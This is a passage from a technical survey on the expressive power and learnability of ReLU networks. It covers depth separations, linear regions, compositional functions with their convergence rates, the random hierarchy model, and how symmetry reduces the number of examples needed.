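Some functions need very large networks even when subtraction is allowed. A matroid on n items specifies which sets of items count as independent, by rules modelled on the linear independence of vectors. The largest independent sets are called bases, and the matroid's base polytope has one vertex for each basis. Given a weight for each item, the polytope's support function returns the total weight of the heaviest basis. Black and colleagues proved that for almost all matroids, every ReLU network that computes this function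 exactly has at least 2^(Ω(n)) units.

Their proof is another counting argument. The number of matroids is doubly exponential in n, but at most 2^(s^c) polytopes whose vertices have only coordinates 0 and 1 can have a virtual extension complexity of s or less, where c is a constant. Unlike the count of bump patterns, this count holds however many bits each weight has, so ReLU networks can't avoid it by using unlimited precision, as Mao and Xu's three-parameter formula would. Black and colleagues also proved that the largest virtual extension complexity of any polygon with n vertices is of order √n. Without subtraction, the largest extension complexity is known only to lie between order √n and order n^(2/3), so whether subtraction helps with the worst polygons is still open. Black and colleagues report that their proofs arose from discussions with ChatGPT, and that they simplified the proofs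 and wrote the text themselves.

The matroid theorem is about networks that compute f_P exactly at every input, but a classifier needs only the correct sign of 1 − f_P(x) and can tolerate some errors. As An and colleagues note, many functions share the same boundary. A small network might therefore approximate the boundary of a matroid polytope well, even though none can compute its support function exactly. For matching, no one has found a polynomial-size network that computes the support function exactly or proved that none exists.

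Subtraction can also replace depth, though it may require many more units. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) concludes that two hidden layers are enough for exact representation. The main difficulty is computing the maximum of n numbers, which takes only n − 1 pairwise comparisons if the number of layers can grow with n. According to *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (2026), none of three constructions with a fixed number of layers is known to have polynomial size. One of them, by Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, starts by writing the maximum as a signed sum of n!·2^(n−2) simpler functions. For ten numbers, that sum has about 929 million terms, whereas the pairwise method needs nine comparisons.

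## What depth adds, and whether training finds it, 2014–2026

Folding produces many facets from few parameters, but only for boundaries with the right symmetry. The number of linear regions is a more general measure of what depth adds. These regions are the connected pieces of the input space on which a ReLU network's score is linear. The class boundary has at most one facet in each region, so the number of regions limits its resolution.

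### Counting linear regions

In 2013, Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio proved that deep networks can have far more linear regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, strengthened the result. They divide the n units of a layer into d groups, one for each input coordinate. A group of p units computes a zigzag,

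max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) − …,

which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises again. It folds an interval of length p onto the interval from 0 to 1. Together, the d zigzags fold p^d unit cubes onto one cube, and whatever the later layers compute on that cube appears in all p^d copies. Each further folding layer multiplies the number of copies by p^d.

In a network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 10 units, the first three layers fold the input space into 5⁶ = 15,625 copies, and the last layer can divide each copy into 56 regions, for a total of 875,000. The 2013 construction guaranteed only about 7,000. A single hidden layer of 40 units has at most 821 regions. The deep network has 371 parameters and the shallow one 161, so extra parameters account for little of the difference.

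A small enough change to the weights preserves all these regions, because each has a positive volume. Random weights therefore have some chance of producing as many regions, but Montúfar and colleagues noted that this chance may be very small.

### The sawtooth

A large number of regions doesn't prove that a shallower network must fail, since the shallower network might approximate the same function with fewer regions. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a simple proof that shallower networks do fail on one family of problems. His "mirror map" equals 2x from 0 to 1/2 and 2(1 − x) from 1/2 to 1, so it folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. Applying the map r times gives a sawtooth with 2^(r−1) teeth, which correctly classifies 2^r evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1.

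The mirror map takes three ReLU units in two layers. For r = 20, a network of 60 units in 40 layers labels all 1,048,576 points correctly. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit bends the score at one point, and the score crosses the threshold at most once between bends. The labels change 1,048,575 times, so such a network needs at least 1,048,574 units.

Intermediate depths fall in between. Adding two piecewise linear functions adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. A ReLU network with L layers of at most m units therefore has at most (2m)^L pieces, and it mislabels at least a fraction

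1/3 − (4/3)·(2m)^L / 2^r

of the points. For r = 100, four layers need about 10 million units each to bring the error below 1/6, whereas the sawtooth network has 300 units in total.

In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) extended the argument to the error averaged over a cube of inputs. For every L, some ReLU network with about 2L³ layers and 3L³ units computes a function that no network with L layers and at most 2^L units can approximate with an average error below 1/64.

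Few labellings benefit from depth in this way. Telgarsky also proved that if points have random labels, a network with p parameters and L layers almost certainly mislabels at least a quarter of them once there are more than about pL² points, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof uses a bound on the VC dimension that depends on the numbers of parameters, units and layers, but not on the number of pieces. For r = 40, the sawtooth has about 10¹² pieces, but its network has only 280 parameters, and the bound is roughly 10 million. Far fewer examples than pieces are therefore enough to identify good weights, if some algorithm can find them.

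Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, also used the sawtooth to multiply two numbers, x and y. A sawtooth followed by a steep step extracts one binary digit of x, and one more unit multiplies y by that digit. For numbers between −1 and 1, multiplying to within 10⁻⁶ takes at most 49 layers of 93 units, or about 4,600 units in total.

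At that accuracy, depth has no advantage. One hidden layer can write xy as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and approximate each square by straight segments, which takes about 2,000 units. But for an error of 10⁻¹², the shallow network needs about 2 million units and the deep one at most about 15,000. Safran and Shamir proved more generally that, for any smooth function that curves over a fixed share of the inputs, a network of fixed depth needs a width that grows as a power of 1/ε for an error of ε. If a moderate number of additions and multiplications can compute the function, the size of a deep network needs to grow only as a power of log(1/ε).

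### Separations in high dimensions

In these examples, depth helps with rapid oscillation or high accuracy, regardless of the number of input coordinates. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a function for which a second hidden layer saves exponentially many units as d grows. The function is close to a sum of about d² thin spherical shells around the origin, each with a value of +1 or −1. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it using a number of units polynomial in d, because the first layer can approximate ‖x‖² and the second can apply a function of one variable to the result. Every network with one hidden layer and at most ce^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c, for some positive constant c.

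Like Barron's theorem, the proof uses the Fourier transform. A unit in the first hidden layer varies in only one direction, so its transform lies on a line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir chose a distribution of inputs that thickens each line into a tube of fixed radius. Far from the origin, a tube covers only about e^(−d) of a sphere. The target is nearly the same in every direction, so its transform is too. The target's shells alternate rapidly, so much of the transform lies far from the origin. Covering that part takes exponentially many tubes, and therefore exponentially many units.

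Safran and Shamir derived a similar result for the indicator function of a ball, which is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. Eldan and Shamir's function is a sum of shells, and each shell is the difference between two balls, so accurate approximations to balls would add up to an accurate approximation to the function. But the sum has about d² terms whose errors can accumulate, so the argument rules out only very accurate approximations. For some distribution of inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units to get its mean squared error below a constant times 1/d⁴, which is 10⁻⁸ times the constant when d = 100. A network with two hidden layers can reach any error δ with a width of order d²/δ.

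### Hard functions with easy boundaries

The ball's indicator is hard for a shallow network to output, but the ball's boundary is easy to represent, as in the sum-of-squares network with one hidden layer. Taking the sign of that network's score gives the indicator. This step applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum, as a hidden unit does, so it acts as another layer.

The difference is even clearer for the d-dimensional counterpart of the square on its corner. Safran and Shamir knew of no way to approximate max(0, |x₁| + … + |x_d| − 1) to better than constant accuracy using one hidden layer with fewer than about 2^d units. Removing the outer maximum leaves an expression that is positive at exactly the same inputs but takes only 2d units.

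Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, showed that this extra step also matters in training. Their network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights and an output unit that clips the result to between 0 and 1. They proved that if the inputs have no preferred direction and meet some mild conditions, gradient descent on the output weights learns the indicator of a ball to any accuracy with polynomially many units, examples and steps. For some of the same distributions, a network with one hidden layer and an unclipped output needs exponentially many units to achieve a squared error below order 1/d⁴.

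Some labels remain hard for one hidden layer even after thresholding. One example is the "inner product mod 2" of two binary strings, which is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. Eldan and Shamir cite a 1993 theorem by Hajnal and colleagues about networks in which every unit, including the output, is a threshold unit. With one hidden layer and weights of polynomial size, such a network needs more than polynomially many units to compute this function, but a small network with two hidden layers can compute it. Parity, which is hard for local kernel methods, is much easier for these networks. One hidden layer of d + 1 threshold units can compute it by counting the 1s and switching the output each time the count increases by one.

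### The accuracy at which separations appear

Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, asked whether high dimension caused the earlier separations. One of the hard functions, due to Daniely, reduces to sin(2πd³‖x‖²), which oscillates faster as d grows. Dividing it by 2πd³ keeps its slope below a constant on the unit ball, but also shrinks its height. For d = 100, the function never exceeds 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so a network that always outputs zero is accurate to within that amount, and the shallow network fails only if the required error is smaller.

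They then proved that functions of this type can't show a separation at fixed accuracy. Suppose a function on the unit ball depends only on ‖x‖ and has a slope of at most 1. One hidden layer can approximate it to within ε everywhere with a width of

exp(O(ε^(−9) log(d/ε))).

For fixed ε, this bound is polynomial in d, but it is useless in practice because the exponent of d is of order 10⁹ at ε = 0.1. They also showed that the width can be polynomial in 1/ε for fixed d, but in general it can't be polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

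A different function does give a separation at fixed accuracy. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, embedded the inner product mod 2 in the unit ball as a continuous function of bounded slope. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with polynomially many units. With one hidden layer, an error below 0.05 requires exponentially many units or exponentially large weights. Their proof randomises an input without changing its correct answer, so a network that is right on average could be used to find the right answer for every input. The theory of threshold circuits shows that a small network with one hidden layer cannot do this.

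The inputs in this example lie mostly near exponentially many separate points. The example needs this unusual distribution, because Hsu and colleagues proved that when inputs are spread evenly through a cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy. The 2024 theorem therefore shows that high dimension alone can make one hidden layer of polynomial width insufficient, but not that it does so for ordinary data.

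Until 2026, no one had proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower network had more than one hidden layer. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved one for every additional layer. For example, three hidden layers with a width of order d⁴ are enough for some function of d = 100 inputs, while two hidden layers leave a squared error of at least 1/24 unless the width exceeds about 3 × 10²⁷. However, the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, and rescaling them to be closer makes the function exponentially steep. For networks with three or more hidden layers, proving the separation without this distance or steepness, while keeping the other assumptions, would also settle long-open problems about threshold circuits.

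### What gradient descent can find

Safran and Shamir trained networks to approximate the indicator function of a ball in 100 dimensions, using 500,000 examples with distances from the origin spread evenly between 0 and 2. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units had a much lower error on new examples than any of four networks with a single hidden layer of 100 to 800 units, although the largest of these had about 80,000 parameters and the deeper network about 10,000. All five had linear outputs and minimised squared error, so the experiment compared how well they reproduced the values 0 and 1, not how well they placed the boundary.

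Trained networks also have far fewer linear regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that a network with N units, d inputs and random initial weights has on average at most of order N^d regions, however the units are arranged in layers. For the earlier example with 40 units and two inputs, this gives 1,600 regions, ignoring constants, compared with 875,000 from folding. In their experiments, the number stayed close to this order throughout training, even when the networks had to memorise random labels. They also found that, before training, a line through the input space crosses a number of regions proportional to N on average. A random network with 60 units, as in the sawtooth example, would therefore have tens of pieces instead of a million.

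These results weaken An and colleagues' case for depth, because they suggest that ordinary training does not produce the exponential gain from folding. Learned boundaries could still have many facets in high dimensions, because N^d itself grows exponentially with d and shallow networks can also have that many regions.

Gradient descent has particular trouble with the functions that best demonstrate the value of depth. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach et al., 2021) proved that if shallow networks can't approximate a function significantly better than a constant guess, gradient descent fails to learn it even with a deep network that could represent it. One of the paper's examples is the sign of Telgarsky's sawtooth.

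A rough calculation for the sawtooth with r = 40 shows why. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the labels correlate with that weight's effect on the output. Suppose this effect changes direction about 1,000 times across the interval at the start of training. The labels alternate about 10¹² times, so they almost cancel, and the correlation is only around 10⁻⁹. Detecting it against random variation takes about 10¹⁸ examples. The VC bound of 10 million implies that far fewer examples contain enough information to identify good weights, but gradient descent can't use that information.

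The ball does not have this problem, because even a crude approximation to −‖x‖² correlates with its indicator function, so training has something to improve on. Depth can help gradient descent when simpler functions capture part of the target function, as they also do in some hierarchical tasks.

### Measuring a trained boundary

Even a small image classifier's decision boundary may have too many facets to count. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, instead estimated the boundary's (d − 1)-dimensional area, which they call its volume. This measures how much the boundary extends and winds rather than its resolution, since a flat boundary and one with many facets can have nearly the same volume.

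Their method uses the fact that, for small ε, the points within ε of a surface fill a volume of about 2ε times its area. They draw random points from a chosen region and test whether the label changes when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction that increases the network's loss. The fraction of points that change label estimates the boundary's area, up to a constant factor. The sampling error doesn't depend on the input dimension, and with 100,000 points the estimated fraction is almost certain to be within 0.01 of its expected value. The test can miss a nearby boundary, so the estimate is in principle a lower bound.

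Limiting the change in each coordinate differs from limiting the straight-line distance. Burfitt and colleagues proved that the ratio between the two distances is nearly constant for a randomly oriented flat boundary in high dimensions, so substituting one for the other only rescales the results. But trained boundaries are not randomly oriented, and the ratio is different for a network that responds mainly to a few pixels. This could account for some of the differences between networks.

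Burfitt and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image. They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5 and trained 10 networks at each setting. The dropout rate is the probability of temporarily removing each unit of the last hidden layer during training. They measured the boundary around the training images and around points where it crosses a line between two images of different classes.

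In the convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the highest test accuracy. With one training method on MNIST, for example, the volume was smallest at a dropout rate of 0.3 and accuracy was highest at about 0.4. But the volume between classes generally increased with dropout, so better networks did not have smaller boundaries everywhere. The abstract's statement that boundary volume is "inversely proportional to classification accuracy" is too strong.

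The fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, accuracy again peaked near the minimum volume around the training images. On Fashion MNIST, that volume fell steadily as dropout increased, and accuracy peaked where the volume between classes was largest.

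## Boundaries composed of functions of few variables, 2017–2026

The functions that best show the value of depth are also hard to learn by gradient descent. A more ordinary kind of function can favour deep networks too, namely one that combines its inputs in stages, a few at a time. A binary tree is the simplest example. With eight inputs, four nodes each combine two inputs into one number, two more nodes combine those numbers in pairs, and a last node combines the two that remain:

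f(x) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

A table of a general function of eight variables, each taking 100 values, has 10¹⁶ entries. A binary tree of two-variable functions with the same eight inputs needs only one table for each of its seven nodes. If the intermediate results also take 100 values, each table has 10,000 entries, for a total of 70,000. A binary tree with d inputs has d − 1 nodes, so the total grows linearly with d.

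The boundary of such a function can still be complicated. If every node multiplies its two inputs, f is the product of all the coordinates. Its sign flips whenever one coordinate changes sign, so the boundary divides the space into 2^d regions with alternating labels.

### One small network for each node

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, considered a deep network with the same shape as the tree. A small network with one hidden layer stands in for each node. Approximating a general β-smooth function of d variables to within ε everywhere takes on the order of ε^(−d/β) hidden units. A node has only two inputs, so it takes ε^(−2/β) units, and the whole tree takes about

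(d − 1)·ε^(−2/β).

Ignoring constants, with β = 2 and ε = 0.01, eight inputs require about 700 units instead of 10⁸, and 1,024 inputs require about 100,000 instead of 10¹⁰²⁴.

Errors at the lower nodes pass through the nodes above them. Poggio and colleagues limit the derivatives so that no node enlarges the largest error in its inputs. The errors then add up to at most ε·log₂ d, because the tree has log₂ d levels. If each node could double an error, the total could reach (d − 1)ε. For 1,024 inputs, each node would then have to be accurate to about 10⁻⁵, and the network would need about 10⁸ units. This is far more than 100,000, though the number of units still grows only polynomially with d.

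The network can have extra connections as long as it contains the tree's. Nodes can also differ in their number of inputs and their smoothness, which determine how many units each one adds. For example, the function |x² − y²| has a corner, so as a general function of two variables with β = 1 it would take about 10,000 units for an error of 0.01, but it takes only about 100 as a smooth polynomial followed by an absolute value, which has one input.

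The comparison with shallow networks is less secure. The figure ε^(−d/β) applies to the hardest β-smooth functions of d variables, which need not be compositions. Poggio and colleagues treat it as natural to assume that shallow networks do as badly on compositions, and they cite the separations by Telgarsky and by Eldan and Shamir as examples. Their theorem about a composed function does not show that shallow networks do worse. It states that, with N units, a shallow network's error is at least of order 2^(−N/(d−1)) and a deep network's is at most of order N^(−4/d). With d = 8 and N = 1,000, these bounds are about 10⁻⁴³ and 0.03, so the shallow network could be more accurate. Poggio and colleagues also state that parity takes exponentially fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one, but one hidden layer of d + 1 threshold units can compute it.

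Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, studied how many examples are needed to estimate such functions in regression, where the observations are noisy numerical values. For a general β-smooth function of d variables, the squared error can fall no faster than n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of examples. If the function is a composition of stages with β at least 1, each stage has a rate of the same form, with d replaced by the number of variables that each of its parts uses. The slowest stage sets the overall rate, which a deep ReLU network can reach up to logarithmic factors.

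Estimating a sum of 20 functions, each of one coordinate, to a squared error of 0.01 takes about 300 observations when β = 2, compared with 10¹² for a general function of 20 variables, again ignoring constants. The final addition uses 20 numbers, but it is so smooth that it does not slow the rate. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that wavelet estimators, which add up fixed local waves of different widths, cannot take full advantage of composition. His networks can have more potential parameters than observations, provided that few of the parameters are non-zero.

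### The optimal rate for classification

Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025) proved a corresponding result for classification in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has a positive label, so the best boundary lies where η = 1/2. They assume that η is a composition of q + 1 stages. Each stage turns one list of numbers into another, in which each number is either a β-smooth function of d* numbers from the old list or the maximum of some of them. The eight-input tree has q = 2 and d* = 2.

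A photograph shows a cat if any part of it does, so for images η might be the maximum of the same kind of score computed at many positions. Taking the maximum of many scores does not change the exponent in the rate.

They also assume a margin condition like Mammen and Tsybakov's, in which the fraction of inputs with |2η − 1| ≤ t is at most a constant times t^s for small t. With s = 0 this is no restriction, while s = ∞ means that no inputs have nearly even odds. For β ≥ 1, the minimax rate for the excess average error is

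n^(−(s+1)β/(d* + (s+2)β)).

With β = 1 and s = 1, the error falls as n^(−2/(d*+3)). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10⁵ examples for d* = 2 and 10^1,003 for d* = 1,000. The table gives the same calculation for other values. A node with 27 inputs could read a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours.

| Examples for excess error 0.01, β = 1, ignoring constants | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
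|---|---|---|---|
| d* = 2 | 10⁸ | 10⁵ | 10^3.5 |
| d* = 4 | 10¹² | 10⁷ | 10^4.5 |
| d* = 27 | 10⁵⁸ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| d* = 1,000 | 10^2,004 | 10^1,003 | 10^502.5 |

A version of the bump argument explains the exponent. Take a problem in which only d* coordinates matter, and divide them into cells of width h. In each cell, let η be slightly above or slightly below one half, independently of the other cells. Smoothness limits the difference to about h^β, and the margin condition lets only a fraction h^(βs) of all inputs fall in such cells. Detecting a bias of h^β takes about h^(−2β) examples in the same cell. There are h^(−d*) cells, so the learner needs about

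n = h^(−d*) × h^(−βs) × h^(−2β)

examples. With fewer, it has to guess in many cells, and its excess error is about h^(βs) × h^β. For d* = 2 and β = s = 1, a width of 0.1 gives 10⁵ examples and an error of 0.01, as in the table. This construction spreads few inputs over many cells. If the density of inputs had a positive minimum, a faster rate might be possible, but Zhang, Shi and Zhou leave the optimal rate for that case open.

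When β is below 1, rough nodes enlarge small errors. A node that takes a square root, for example, can turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.01. The β in the formula then becomes β^(q+1). With β = 1/2, s = 1 and d* = 2, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10⁷ examples for a single stage but 10¹⁹ for three.

### What the rate leaves out

The exponent does not depend on the input dimension d, but the constants can. A learner has to discover which inputs each node uses. This need not require much information, since the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image form only 4.7 million pairs, and 23 bits are enough to identify one of them. In the proof for neural networks, however, the constant grows roughly as d log d, which for CIFAR-10 is a factor of about 25,000 in the error. With d* = 2 and β = s = 1, compensating for this factor would take 10¹¹ times as many examples. The constant in Zhang, Shi and Zhou's lower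 bound does not depend on d, so the true effect of extra inputs on the error may be much smaller.

The constants also depend on the number of stages and on K, the largest number of intermediate results that a stage may produce. In a binary tree with d inputs, K is d/2 and the number of stages is log₂ d. Both grow with d, so the theorem leaves open whether a tree with a million inputs needs more examples than one with eight.

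In the most extreme case, s = ∞, the error falls as (log n)/n for every d*, even with a network of fixed size, but the constant in the proof grows quickly with d*. If β = 1 and η always differs from one half by more than 1/4, the constant is larger than 6^(4d*), which is about 1.7 million for d* = 2 and 10⁶² for d* = 20.

These guarantees apply to the network with the lowest average hinge loss on the training examples among all networks of a suitable size, not to the one that gradient descent finds. If labels y are +1 and −1, the hinge loss of a score f(x) is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). Similarly, in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, a network achieves the optimal rate only if training brings it close to the lowest possible training error.

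Many classifiers instead minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). With d* = 2, β = 1 and no margin condition, Zhang, Shi and Zhou's bounds imply that reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10⁸ examples with the hinge loss and 10¹² with the logistic loss. They conclude that the logistic loss is less efficient, but the 10¹² figure comes from an upper bound on the error, so it does not prove that the logistic loss needs that many examples.

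### Composition is not enough

Almost every useful function is a composition of simple steps. A computer program that finishes in a moderate number of steps unrolls into a moderate-sized circuit whose gates each take one or two inputs. A ReLU unit can compute the gate "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1), and "not x" is 1 − x. So every efficiently computable function of binary inputs has a representation with d* = 2. Poggio and colleagues themselves noted that composition in this broad sense does not guarantee a good approximation. Poggio returned to the link between efficient computation and composition in a 2023 paper, and *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) also covers it.

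The link helps to explain why deep networks of moderate size can represent so many functions, and it also limits the number of examples needed. Describing a circuit of 10,000 gates takes about 300,000 bits, or about 31 bits per gate to specify its type and the sources of its two inputs. By a standard argument, any circuit of this size that fits all of about 20 million correctly labelled examples will, with high probability, have an error below 1%.

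Such a circuit can exist but be infeasible to find. For example, the label might be one bit of an encrypted message, produced by a cipher with a secret 128-bit key. This label is a composition of simple gates, and a few hundred examples typically contain enough information to determine the key. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible method can predict the label much better than by guessing. The assumption of composition therefore explains learning only if the examples also provide a feasible way to find the parts.

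### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial tasks in which the parts can be found. A class label produces a group of s high-level features, each of those produces a group of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The last level is the input, which has d = s^L features. Each feature is one of v symbols and can be represented by any of m groups, like synonyms. The rules assign these groups at random, but no two features at the same level share one.

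Generating an input takes (d − 1)/(s − 1) choices among m synonyms. With C classes, there are thus

C·m^((d−1)/(s−1))

possible inputs, a number exponential in d. Shallow networks in the study needed a number of examples proportional to this total. Deep convolutional networks trained by gradient descent needed only about

C·m^L.

Since L is log d / log s, this is a power of d. Take s = 2, L = 4 and C = m = v = 8, so an input has 16 features. The deep network then needs about 8⁵ = 32,768 examples, while there are 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs. Adding a fifth level doubles the number of features to 32, which raises the number of examples needed to about 262,144 and the number of possible inputs to 8 × 10²⁸.

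Correlations account for the smaller number. In the example with 16 features, the lowest level has 64 possible pairs. Among 32,768 examples, a given pair appears at a given position with a given class about 64 times. Chance makes this count vary by about 8, or 12.5%. The random rules also make some pairs more common in some classes than in others. After passing through the levels above, these real differences are about as large as the chance variation. With many fewer examples, the chance variation would hide them.

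Synonyms have the same correlations with the class, because they stand for the same higher-level feature. Once the correlations are detectable, a network can learn to treat synonyms alike, which leaves a problem with one level fewer. Training produced internal representations that stayed the same when one synonym replaced another, although the designers had not built this symmetry of the task into the network.

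*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a variant in which no low-level feature is informative about the feature above it. With s = v = m = 2, this variant is parity. The rules divide four pairs of binary features equally between two higher-level features, which can happen in six ways. Four of these make the higher-level feature a copy or the opposite of one of the two lower features, and the other two make it depend on whether the lower features are equal. If every node has a rule of the second kind, the class depends on the parity of all the inputs, and no smaller group of inputs is correlated with it. Gradient descent then has no partial signal to improve on, even though the tree and the number of inputs per node are the same as before.

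### Evidence from images and language

One argument from physics for hierarchy in natural data is that many physical processes are local at each of a series of scales, and that objects consist of parts that are themselves objects. Poggio and colleagues found this argument unsatisfactory because local physics does not guarantee easy questions. Local rules can carry out any computation, as in the Game of Life, where each cell in a grid changes according to its neighbours. They also pointed out that composition is a property of the task, not of the image. For example, deciding whether a photograph has an odd number of bright pixels is a parity problem even if the photograph shows a cat. They conjectured instead that the brain's wiring favours questions that the brain can answer in local stages.

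Later studies tested for signs of hierarchy in the data. In *A phase transition in diffusion models reveals the hierarchical nature of data* (2025), Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart added noise to ImageNet photographs and then removed it with a diffusion model, a type of model that generates images by removing noise. For hierarchical data, their theory predicts that the class will usually survive up to some level of noise and then change abruptly, while small details change gradually. The results matched this prediction, and images that had changed class could still contain low-level elements of the original. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2025), Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues found that the changes produced by adding and removing noise occur in correlated chunks, in both images and text. The chunks are largest near the noise level where the class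 changes, which also agrees with the hierarchical theory.

These predictions are quantitative, so they are better evidence than the general observation that objects have parts. But they describe how the data vary, not how labels depend on the data, and they don't measure d* or β for any classification task. In 2026, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predicted learning curves for language from measured correlations between words. Their theory did not require a tree, so its success supports the condition that makes the random hierarchy model learnable more directly than it supports the hierarchy itself.

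Poggio and colleagues tested whether local processing helps with real labels by training two five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, both with 3 by 3 filters. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other learned separate filter weights for each position. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks with two and five layers. Poggio and colleagues concluded that local processing matters more than shared weights. However, their training images included shifted copies, which gave the network without shared weights some of the information that sharing provides, so the experiment may understate the value of sharing.

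Zhang, Shi and Zhou's theorem can't explain this performance by local processing alone. First-layer filters take 27 numbers as input, and second-layer filters take 144, because the first layer produces 16 numbers at each position. If η had nodes with this many inputs and β = s = 1, an excess error of 0.1 would take 10¹⁵ examples for 27 inputs and more than 10⁷³ for 144. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would be enough for nodes with at most six inputs. Larger nodes would have to be very smooth, with β above 4 for 27 inputs and above 22 for 144, or simple in some other way, such as a weighted sum followed by a threshold.

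## How much symmetry saves, 2012–2026

The shared filters of a convolutional network suit photographs because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the image. Building in this symmetry is another way to describe a complicated boundary with few parameters.

A classifier f is invariant to a transformation g if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x, where g·x is the transformed input. A layer L is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way, so that L(g·x) = g·L(x). A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 shifts, including the one that leaves it in place, if pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. A convolutional layer is equivariant to these shifts because it computes a filter's response at every position, so shifting the image shifts the map of responses by the same amount. The average of the map over all positions stays the same under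 any shift, so a classifier that uses only such averages is invariant.

If a classifier is invariant to shifts, its boundary contains the shifted copies of each of its facets. A filter as large as the image has 1,024 weights, but applying it at every position is equivalent to using 1,024 hidden units with 1,048,576 weights in total. The folding network saves parameters in the same way, with reflections instead of shifts.

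Equivariance usually requires careful design. In *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) use a two-dimensional example to show that a layer of ReLU units is not equivariant to rotation. A half turn takes the vector (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which the layer turns into (0, 0), but applying the layer first and the half turn second gives (−1, −1). Even convolutional networks are only approximately equivariant to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) attributes most of this error to aliasing, the distortion that arises when a grid of pixels is too coarse for the detail in a signal.

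### Four ways to impose a symmetry

Convolution builds the symmetry into the network. Data augmentation leaves the network unchanged and adds transformed copies of the training examples. One can also train an ordinary classifier and average its score over all transformed copies of each new input. Mallat's scattering transform (2012) uses fixed wavelet filters instead of learned ones. It filters an image, takes absolute values and averages them over positions. It also filters the absolute values again to recover some of the detail lost in averaging.

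Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, compared three of these options for kernel methods that minimise squared error. Augmentation with every transformed copy gives exactly the same result as a kernel with the symmetry built in, but needs more computation. Averaging the scores of an ordinary kernel method saves almost no examples. With too few examples, such a method learns only the low-degree polynomial part of the target function, which is already nearly invariant. Averaging therefore leaves that part almost unchanged and can't supply the rest.

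There are 435 products of two different pixels in a row of 30, and an ordinary method has to estimate a coefficient for each. If the answer doesn't change when the row shifts and wraps around, all pairs the same distance apart must have the same coefficient, which leaves 15 to estimate. Mei and colleagues proved that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in a high dimension d, learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d^ℓ examples with an ordinary kernel and d^(ℓ−1) with a shift-invariant one. Their simulations with d = 30 matched this prediction for degrees 1, 2 and 3.

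For a 32 by 32 image, symmetry reduces the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial of degree 2 from about a million to about a thousand. The reduction factor does not always equal the number of transformations. A signal made of d waves can shift by any fraction of its length, so it has infinitely many shifts, but the number of examples needed falls only by a factor of about d.

Mei and colleagues also tested the kernels on handwritten digits from MNIST, shifting each image by a random amount. The invariant kernel needed far fewer examples than the ordinary one to reach the same error. The saving grew roughly in proportion to the number of image frequencies they kept, then levelled off as the added frequencies became weaker.

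### Finite and continuous symmetries

A polynomial of low degree is much easier to learn than an arbitrary boundary. Symmetry helps less when a function is known only to be smooth. A group is a set of transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the result of doing any two in succession. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) proved that, for smooth functions, symmetry under a finite group helps at most as much as multiplying the sample size by the size of the group. The exponent in the rate at which error falls with sample size stays the same, and they showed that no method can improve on this over the whole class.

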